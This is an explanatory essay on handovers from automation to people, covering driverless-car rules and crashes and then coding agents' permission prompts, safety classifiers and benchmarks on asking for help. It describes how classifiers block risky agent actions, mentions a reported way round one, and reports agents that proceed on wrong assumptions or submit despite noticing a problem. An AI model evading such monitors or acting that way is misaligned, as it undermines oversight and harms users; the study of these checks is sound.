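On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving in general, including cars with no driver. They are a global technical regulation, which countries write into their own laws, and UN Regulation 185, under which countries recognise one another's approvals. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a company that sells vehicle security software, says the two texts have the same technical requirements. A system that needs someone to take over must check that the person is ready. If nobody responds, the car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", the new rules' name for the minimal risk condition.

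The rules set few numerical requirements. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley writes that the draft requires manufacturers to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley adds that the global regulation does not automatically change US law.

A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and only if no more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had predicted that the rules would take effect sooner, about a month after the vote.

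Governments are still working out the details of the handover. GlobalAutoRegs lists changes that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed in early October 2026. If the person was not properly engaged when the handover time ran out, the car would have to abandon the handover and stop safely. The automated system would also reduce its steering and braking gradually as the person took over, and could take full control again if the car became unsafe. Sharing control in this way would help with the unsteady steering that Merat and colleagues measured for up to 40 seconds after the automation switched off.

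China is more specific about where the car should stop. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a mandatory standard published in July 2026 requires a level 3 car to be able to change lanes and aim for the roadside if its user does not respond. The car may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes reaching the roadside unsafe. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

### Tempe: 5.6 seconds

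On 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing as an automated car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Its software was meant to drive an entire test route but was still under development, so Uber relied on a safety driver to supervise it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk, as the car approached at about 45 mph (72 km/h).

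| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, though she was now partly in the car's lane |
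| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was crossing the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

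The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay for the software to check the danger or the driver to take over, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car did not alert the driver when the delay began.

When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent the collision. In that case, the software was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gently, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). If the brakes had slowed the car at the limit of 7 metres per second squared from the moment the software registered the emergency, the car would have hit her at about 17 mph (28 km/h).

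Uber's software disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while it was driving the car, partly because the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crossing with its braking system on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The safety driver was streaming a television programme on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it, including five of the last six seconds. In tests under the same lighting, a police officer could see a person standing at the edge of the road from 194 metres away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

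She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and the experiments on complacency suggest that many people would have watched less closely by then. Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car, and it rarely checked the video it had of its drivers. After the crash, it restored the second person, monitored drivers' attention as they worked, and changed the software to keep an object's history and to brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision.

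The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and traced several contributing factors to Uber's poor safety culture. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The case resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that this driver could probably have prevented the death by watching the road.

Hard braking matters even when a collision is unavoidable. In January 2026, a driverless car belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, who had minor injuries. The draft UN rules that Sidley describes require a car to try to reduce the severity of a crash it cannot avoid.

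### Autopilot and the last second

Uber employed and trained its safety driver, but Tesla's Autopilot gives ordinary owners a similar job. Autopilot, a level 2 system, steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. In 2021 the US road regulator, NHTSA, began investigating why Teslas using Autopilot kept hitting emergency vehicles stopped on the road.

In June 2022, NHTSA reported on 16 such crashes, some involving road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of 8 seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with more detailed data, no driver braked or steered away between five and two seconds before impact, yet most appeared to be passing the system's checks for hands on the wheel.

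The NHTSA figure is not evidence that Autopilot switched itself off so that Tesla could leave the crashes out of its statistics, as some critics suspected. Tesla says it counts any crash in which Autopilot was on within the last five seconds, and NHTSA's reporting order used a window of 30 seconds. A driver who grabs the wheel or brakes at the last moment also turns Autopilot off. Whatever the reason it turns off, a driver who gets control less than a second before a crash has no time to use it, so the drivers in these crashes could have prevented them only by watching the road while Autopilot was still on.

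NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of these crashes, and in 59 it was at least five seconds. The agency linked foreseeable misuse of Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes. It concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers were too weak given how freely they could use the system, which left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

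Tesla disagreed with the regulator's analysis, but in December 2023 it recalled more than 2 million cars in the United States for a software update that added more prominent warnings and further checks. It says that the driver is always responsible and that Tesla drivers crash less often per mile with Autopilot on. The comparison is weak evidence because people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile anyway.

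NHTSA opened a second investigation in 2024 after updated cars also crashed. The agency questioned why owners had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse it. In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds responsible for a fatal 2019 crash, in which the driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla said it would appeal.

### Pulling over with a person underneath

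A driverless car avoids these supervision problems, but it has to choose the right way to stop. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise had the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent review what happened next, and they published their findings in January 2024.

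The Cruise car braked hard but still hit the woman, ran over her and stopped with her underneath. Its software detected the collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. The car was programmed to clear the traffic lane after a minor side impact, so it started moving again towards the kerb. It dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

A camera on the car's left side showed her legs throughout, but the software failed to detect that she was trapped under the car. The car stopped again only because its wheels were turning at inconsistent speeds, which the software classified as a vehicle fault. She survived with severe injuries.

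Pulling over is often better than stopping in place, and San Francisco's fire department had complained for months about driverless cars that stopped in the way of its crews. But after a collision, a car should stay still until someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath or in front of it. Cruise's car, like the cooling valves at Fukushima, carried out a reasonable response to an event that had not happened. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how the software responded to collisions.

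California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash. The state said Cruise had not shown it the part of the video with the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, but that a poor internet connection probably kept the regulators from seeing it. It also found that the staff did not describe the dragging aloud. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

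The new UN rules let manufacturers decide much of how and where a car stops. Under draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, but it could be in its lane, on the shoulder, beyond the motorway exit or in the nearest parking spot. *ADS* (2026), from the engineering society SAE, identifies a related gap, which is that manufacturers need not report a stop as a failure if the car reached the required state, even if it did so in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way.

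### Asking someone in a control room

A driverless car can also ask a person elsewhere for help. In a paper on the October GlobalAutoRegs list, the UK government divides remote support into four kinds:

- Remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes from a distance.
- Remote assistance, in which a person supplies information while the car continues to drive itself.
- Remote fleet management, in which staff observe the vehicles without driving them.
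- Remote termination, which disables the automation until someone lifts the ban.

Waymo's helpers mostly provide remote assistance. A car in an unusual situation can send them live and recorded camera views and a 3D map of what its sensors detect, according to TechYes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*, an unofficial copy of a news article. A helper might confirm that a road is closed or suggest a way around a parked lorry. Waymo says its software can reject the suggestion and remains in control of the car.

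With this division of work, the car does not need a person for its fastest decisions. A helper needs time to understand the pictures, so the car has to brake for a pedestrian by itself. It can request help with a closed road because it has time to wait for the answer, as long as it waits somewhere safe.

Companies use far fewer helpers than cars. Cruise said in 2023 that it had about one helper for every 15 to 20 vehicles, and that its cars received help 2 to 4% of the time. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 helpers were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Such ratios can work well if the cars need help at different times, but they are a poor guide to how long a car will wait when many need help at once.

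Suppose 70 helpers serve 1,000 cars and take 30 seconds to answer each question, so they can answer 140 questions a minute. If each car asks one question every half hour of driving, the helpers receive about 33 a minute. Hardly any car has to queue, and about 16 are stopped at any moment while a helper answers.

If something makes every car ask for help after only five minutes of driving, the helpers can no longer keep up. Each car then cycles through driving, queueing and getting an answer. With 1,000 cars and 140 answers a minute, the average cycle lasts 1,000 ÷ 140 = 7.1 minutes. The car drives for 5 minutes, waits in the queue for about 1.6 minutes and spends half a minute getting the answer. Roughly 300 of the 1,000 cars are therefore stopped at any moment. The figures are invented, but they show how a sixfold increase in questions can produce nearly twenty times as many stopped cars.

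### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped at dark signals with their hazard lights blinking. Some stopped in the middle of intersections, so other drivers had to swerve around them.

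Waymo published its explanation three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes send a helper a request to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. It caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, and the backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. This was equivalent to an alarm flood, except that each unanswered request could leave a car blocking the road.

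Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was small. They worked in smaller outages, but Waymo acknowledged that they no longer suited the size of its fleet. A check that makes each car slightly safer can make the whole fleet more disruptive if one event triggers it in every car.

Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights, and said it paused the service while officials were asking residents to stay off the streets. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025), in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, report that at least one city official said the cars had impeded emergency vehicles, which Waymo's account does not mention. Both sides could be right about the traffic, since that many dead lights would have caused jams without any driverless cars, and stalled cars would have made them worse.

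Waymo had its cars pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. The service resumed a day later, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Outside auditors had approved Waymo's remote assistance programme the month before. TechYes notes that the video a helper needs may be hard to send during a large power cut. Waymo blamed the backlog, not the network. But a longer outage could increase the number of questions and weaken the connection at the same time, much as one faulty sensor at Buncefield disabled several alarms.

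Crash statistics do not capture this kind of harm, such as when a car holds up an ambulance without hitting anything. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. That is encouraging evidence about collisions, though it comes from the company.

Waymo responded by sending its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". The cars then ask their human helpers fewer questions, which shortens the queue. This is sensible where the helpers nearly always said yes, but it also removes the human check at crossings where a helper would have said no. Waymo has not published how often helpers said no.

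California's two regulators of driverless cars reviewed the outage, and IoT Insider reports that one of them, the Department of Motor Vehicles, was writing rules on how quickly and reliably remote staff must respond. The proposals for the UN rules in October 2026 address the same weakness. The European Commission wants manufacturers to have a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, and the UK suggests rules for what a car must do when expected remote support does not come. One solution would be a time limit like the one on Frankfurt's train doors. If no helper answered within, say, 20 seconds, the car would treat the intersection as a four-way stop, cross when the way was clear, and park at the next safe place.

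## When do LLM-based agents stop and ask a person?

A coding agent can wait for an answer without blocking traffic, so its developers can let it ask for help more freely than Waymo's cars do. But every question takes up someone's time, and an agent that asks about everything saves its user no work. An agent stops either because the software around the model halts it before certain actions, regardless of the model's output, or because the model itself requests a person's help.

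### Permission prompts and plans

The simplest design is the permission prompt. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has several modes that differ in what the agent may do without asking. In manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent can read files freely but needs the user's approval for most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. A looser mode also lets it edit files in the user's working folder without asking. Another skips nearly all the checks, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments, where a mistake can't spread to other systems.

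Manual mode corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the action waits until the person approves it. This is a problem for jobs that run unattended overnight. For these, a developer can list the permitted actions in advance, and Claude Code refuses all others instead of waiting.

In plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, but normally can't edit the user's code until the user approves the plan. When the plan is ready, the user can let the agent work under automatic checks, choose to review each edit, or send the agent back to keep planning. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, so they seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. A plan shows what a whole series of actions is for before any of them takes effect. It can't cover what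 the agent discovers later, such as a test database that turns out to hold live customer records.

### Questions and returned control

After a discovery like that, the model has to choose to ask. Claude Code gives it a tool for asking the user a question, and no permission mode answers on the user's behalf. The tool doesn't help if the model doesn't realise that it is missing something.

An agent can also give the task back to the user. *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, by Shivam, describes how Operator, a web-browsing agent OpenAI introduced in 2025, could return control when it met a problem it could not solve. This is a handover, but a half-completed order form stays as it is while the user reads it.

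### Automatic checks before the person

Developers have also put a second model between the agent and the user to reduce the number of permission prompts. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reported the launch of one such system on 24 March. The second model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions before they run. It blocks those that go beyond the user's request, affect systems it doesn't recognise, or seem to follow hostile instructions the agent has read. By default, it blocks actions such as sending sensitive data to outside addresses and deleting cloud storage in bulk.

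When an action is blocked, the agent can first look for a safer way or ask the user for permission, so a block doesn't always reach the user. Claude Code falls back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers from 14 August, and on 22 October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

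The limits of three and twenty work somewhat like a trip in an industrial plant, except that reaching one brings in a person. They count blocked actions regardless of how dangerous each action was. An agent that tries once to delete a company's backups, is blocked, and then finds a harmless alternative may never trigger the fallback, although its user would probably want to know about the attempt.

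Cursor, a rival coding tool, checks each action in a fixed order. According to its *Auto-review Run Mode*, actions on an approved list run immediately, and others run in a sandbox (a restricted environment) if possible. For the rest, a classifier can allow the action, send the agent to look for another approach, or ask the user.

Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once. Some business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. These figures show that the agent interrupts people less, but they don't measure whether it does so at the right moments.

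The agent also has some influence over what the user sees. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the user gets an approval prompt if the agent still thinks a blocked action makes sense. Cursor warns that the classifier sometimes allows actions it should block and blocks actions it should allow, and that it is "not a security boundary".

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer for requests to go beyond its sandbox, such as to edit files outside the permitted folders or visit a new website. But requests to operate an app on the user's computer still go directly to the user, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

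### Staff who finish the task

Some companies pass the problem to their own workers instead of the user. In September 2026, Meta was testing a "human concierge" for Muse, a personal agent that can phone American businesses. Contractors quietly handled some of the calls, according to The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters report based on internal posts. Shivam adds that Meta had switched the feature on for half its employees. One employee had found that an insurance company kept hanging up when it recognised an AI caller.

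Some of Meta's tests suggested that human callers could succeed 95 to 98% of the time, more often than the AI alone. But employees worried that private information would reach call-centre workers, and one found a contractor's racist reference in the transcript of his call. A Meta vice-president admitted that starting without proper disclosure was "a miss" and said the company had withdrawn the feature for now.

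Google had relied on people in the same way. In 2019 it said that a human caller began about a quarter of the calls by Duplex, its telephone booking system, and that a person had to step in on 15% of the others. People therefore took part in roughly 36% of all calls (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.15). Such staff can be available when the user is not, but they know less about what the user wants. If the company doesn't disclose their role, the user can't tell how much of the agent's apparent reliability comes from people.

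### When a question is worth its cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give a rule for when an agent should ask. Asking costs a fixed amount of a person's time. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right, but if it is wrong, someone has to pay for the error. On average, acting therefore costs:

(1 − chance of being right) × cost of an error

The agent should ask whenever this is more than the cost of asking, which means whenever:

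chance of being right < 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

If an error is 4 times as bad as asking a question, an agent should ask when its confidence is below 1 − 1/4, or 75%. If an error is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 99%. KnowNo, a method for household robots, instead sets its threshold to reach a target success rate.

The rule works only if the agent's estimate of its own chances is accurate. An agent that is overconfident by 20 percentage points believes it has reached 75% when its true chance is only 55%:

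| Cost of an error, in questions | Ask below | An agent overconfident by 20 points acts from | Average cost of acting at that point, in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 55% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 99% | 79% | 21 |

An underconfident agent asks too often, but it wastes at most one question per decision. The harm from overconfidence has no such limit, so it becomes far greater as the stakes rise.

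The calculation also assumes that the person always gives the right answer. Suppose people wrongly approve or choose something harmful in 10% of cases. Asking then leaves a 10% chance of the same error, and the threshold at a ratio of 4 falls from 75% to 65%. An agent gains less from asking unreliable reviewers, and a developer may need another safeguard for the most serious errors.

### How eight models chose

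DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested two models from each of four families (Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral) on five sets of recorded human decisions. In the four main sets, the models had to predict whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films someone would prefer. The fifth set, about whom a driverless car should save in a moral dilemma, was a secondary check. Content filters prevented the two GPT-5 models from being tested on one or two of the sets.

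Each model first made a prediction, then decided whether to act on it or pass it to a person. It usually received a hint with an accuracy figure, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. This let the researchers measure how often the model asked for help at each accuracy level and estimate the level at which it would ask half the time.

This implicit threshold ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two other models. A threshold over 100% means that the fitted line stayed above one half even where the hint was always right. None of the thresholds was wrong in itself, because nobody had told the models in these runs how serious an error would be. But model size and family did not predict the thresholds. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%. If a company replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini,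 its agent might ask far less often even with the same instructions.

The researchers estimated each model's confidence in its own accuracy by removing the hint and measuring how often the model asked a person. In 66% of 304 combinations of model and situation, the model acted as if it were more accurate than it was. This measure is indirect, since a model may not ask for other reasons. GPT-5-mini's average estimated confidence of 80% was close to its average accuracy of 78%, but its estimated confidence was 38 points too low in one group of loan decisions and 27 points too high in one group of comments.

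The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as asking, and scored their choices against the 75% rule:

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B, correct choices | GPT-5-mini, correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

More reasoning did not help the Qwen model when it wasn't told the costs, because it predicted more accurately but also asked less. When it was told the costs and could reason more, it could work out whether a question was worth its cost. A developer can therefore improve an agent's choices by stating the costs and letting it reason more, although GPT-5-mini still chose wrongly about one time in eight.

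Training at first seemed to work much better. The researchers fine-tuned the Qwen model on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with the cost of asking. The model then made the right choice almost every time, even for the film preferences, which were not in its training.

But the hint gave the model its accuracy, which is the hardest number for an agent to know. Training had taught the model the arithmetic, but not how to estimate this number. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84%. That average includes decisions where errors were so serious that asking was nearly always right. At a ratio of 4, the model chose correctly only 48 to 68% of the time, not much better than chance.

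*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) finds the same obstacle for agents that ask a stronger model instead of a person. It shows mathematically that its method works only to the extent that the weaker model's estimates are accurate, and it leaves open whether current models' estimates are good enough. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested mostly small or older models, on tasks with only two possible answers. An agent changing a company's software can be wrong in many more ways, and may not detect that there is a choice to make.

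### Noticing that something is missing

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice such gaps. They removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. In one database task, the agent had to count "quick" pit stops without being told what counted as quick. The agent could question a simulated colleague, which gave the missing information only if a question was about one of the gaps.

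| Model | Database tasks solved when told everything | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Programming tasks solved when told everything | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

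A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

Trinh and colleagues deliberately made the test harsh. They chose gaps that an agent could not fill by guessing or searching, and the agent had to resolve all of them to pass. Even an agent with an 80% chance of spotting each gap would find all four in a typical task only about 41% of the time. The low pass rates therefore exaggerate how often agents would fail at everyday work, where many guesses turn out fine. The share of gaps that agents asked about is more informative. On the programming tasks, no model asked about as many as 40% of them.

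The GPT models failed mostly by going ahead on wrong assumptions, and they seldom asked a person. Claude more often recognised that it was stuck, but in 45% of one category of its failures on database tasks, it noted the problem in its reasoning and still submitted an answer. Noticing a problem and acting on it are evidently separate skills, as they were for Casner's pilots when their instruments failed.

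Asking everything at the start would not solve this, because many of the gaps became visible only once the work had begun. When Claude had only the task description and could not explore the database, it asked about 11% of the gaps, down from 61%. Training can help, though. The researchers rewarded a smaller open model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones, and it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database work also improved its programming results, and vice versa.

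*ClarEval* (2026) also gives coding agents ambiguous tasks, but it instructs them to ask rather than guess. It therefore tests how well an agent asks more than whether it would ask without being told to.

A newer benchmark suggests that more recent models still have trouble. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study still in progress in November, gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. When the models had to ask a simulated staff member for some of the facts, their first plans were unworkable on 58% (GPT-6.1 Sol, the best model) to 98% of the tasks, compared with 5 to 28% when they had all the facts from the start.

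Tang and colleagues also measured whether a question was worth asking. Suppose two vans are collecting passengers, and each has a deadline for returning to the depot. The agent needs to know the first van's deadline if it changes the best route, but asking about the second van's deadline is wasted if the same plan is best whatever the answer. The researchers calculated the value of a question exactly by finding how badly the safest single plan could turn out if the agent did not know the fact.

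Before submitting their first plans, the three models that regularly asked questions learned 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41% of similar-sounding facts that made no difference. They showed only a slight preference for useful questions, and that preference disappeared on the larger tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions on each larger task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

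The test was harder than an ordinary conversation because one rule stopped the simulated staff from answering general questions such as "any other constraints?", which a real dispatcher might well answer. But real people don't always volunteer what an agent needs either. In sessions with 19 human participants, when people rejected a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it.

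The models, including one that asked almost no questions, improved their plans considerably after rejections. A company can use rejections this way where a person checks a plan before anyone acts on it. They can't replace asking first when the agent's first attempt would make a payment or delete a file.

### How often Claude stops in practice

Benchmarks show what agents miss under test conditions, but not how often they stop for the people who use them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million single actions by agents that its customers had built, and roughly 500,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude classified the records itself, because privacy rules kept researchers from reading them. These were its most common reasons for stopping in Claude Code:

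| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Most of these stops concerned preferences or missing information. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more as tasks got harder, but its questions increased faster and outnumbered their interruptions.

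This suggests that the model can partly detect its own uncertainty. Anthropic cautions that Claude may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. A count of questions also leaves out the ones that Claude should have asked but didn't. In the tests by Trinh and colleagues, Claude found more of the gaps in database tasks than any other model but still missed 39% of them.

Users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

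That is plausible, but the figures have other explanations. A user who approves every action has less reason to interrupt, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks. People who complete 750 sessions within a few months are also unusually keen, so their habits may not show how an ordinary user would change. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The study does not measure how many dangerous actions users caught.

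Customers' agents seemed to involve a person in some way in 73% of their actions. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 in every million. People took part in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement when there was none. But a customer's staff may have reviewed some of the work later, which the records would not show. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests. The data also come from one company's models, and nearly half the customers' actions were in software engineering, where people can test the results more easily than in law or medicine.

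The study covers late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode launched. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but according to its guide to the permission modes, auto mode encourages the model to keep working without asking clarifying questions unless the user's instructions rely on them. Auto mode has been the default for many subscribers since August, so Claude may now ask them questions less often than it asked the users in the study.

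## Do human approvals catch an agent's dangerous actions?

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users, so a classifier began to decide whether to allow actions that people had been approving by hand. Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment in which people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

### One dangerous command per session

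Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and answered Claude Code's permission prompts. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

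The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding a person behind the classifier would have helped very little. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that got past it, or about 5%, which is a smaller share than they refused overall. The two checks do not fail independently, probably because some dangerous commands are hard to recognise. By process engineers' measure, the classifier cut the risk about ninefold, close to the tenfold reduction they credit to an operator who answers an alarm, while the testers alone cut it by a factor of less than 1.2.

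Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. The drop looks like approval fatigue, the decline in people's scrutiny as they answer many prompts, and it resembles the train drivers' habit of cancelling warnings. But the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

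Fatigue also explains only part of the problem. Even early in a session, people missed about five dangerous commands in six.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that made the product the default. The testers had no files or customers of their own to lose, and may have wanted to finish the job and get paid. A developer working on a live database might check commands more carefully. The planted command may also have been unrelated to the tester's task, which would help a classifier that blocks actions beyond the user's request to catch it.

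The figures for dangerous commands leave out false alarms. A classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless, so the 89% means little without the share of harmless commands the classifier blocked. Anthropic does not give that share for this experiment.

These weaknesses could change the size of the gap but are unlikely to reverse it, because the classifier caught more than six times as many commands. The programmer Willison accepted that the classifier was better than constant approvals, but noted that it still missed 11% of the commands and wanted more independent confirmation of its defences against hostile instructions. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company working with Anthropic, had attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Later in August, *Breaking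 Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) relayed an outside researcher's report of a way round the classifier.

### What people approve in ordinary work

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). This is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous request and nothing else would still approve 99.9% of them. The same users reject 39% of plans, though many users may have wanted a different approach rather than seen a danger.

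Many users also avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had turned off permission checks at some point or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Anthropic compared actual harm under manual approval and in auto mode, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The accounts involved had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

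The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it does not show how often either mode leads to harm overall. If Anthropic's systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have a higher rate of serious harm per session. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The figures are consistent with the experiment but could not establish its conclusion alone.

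### Prompts that people can understand

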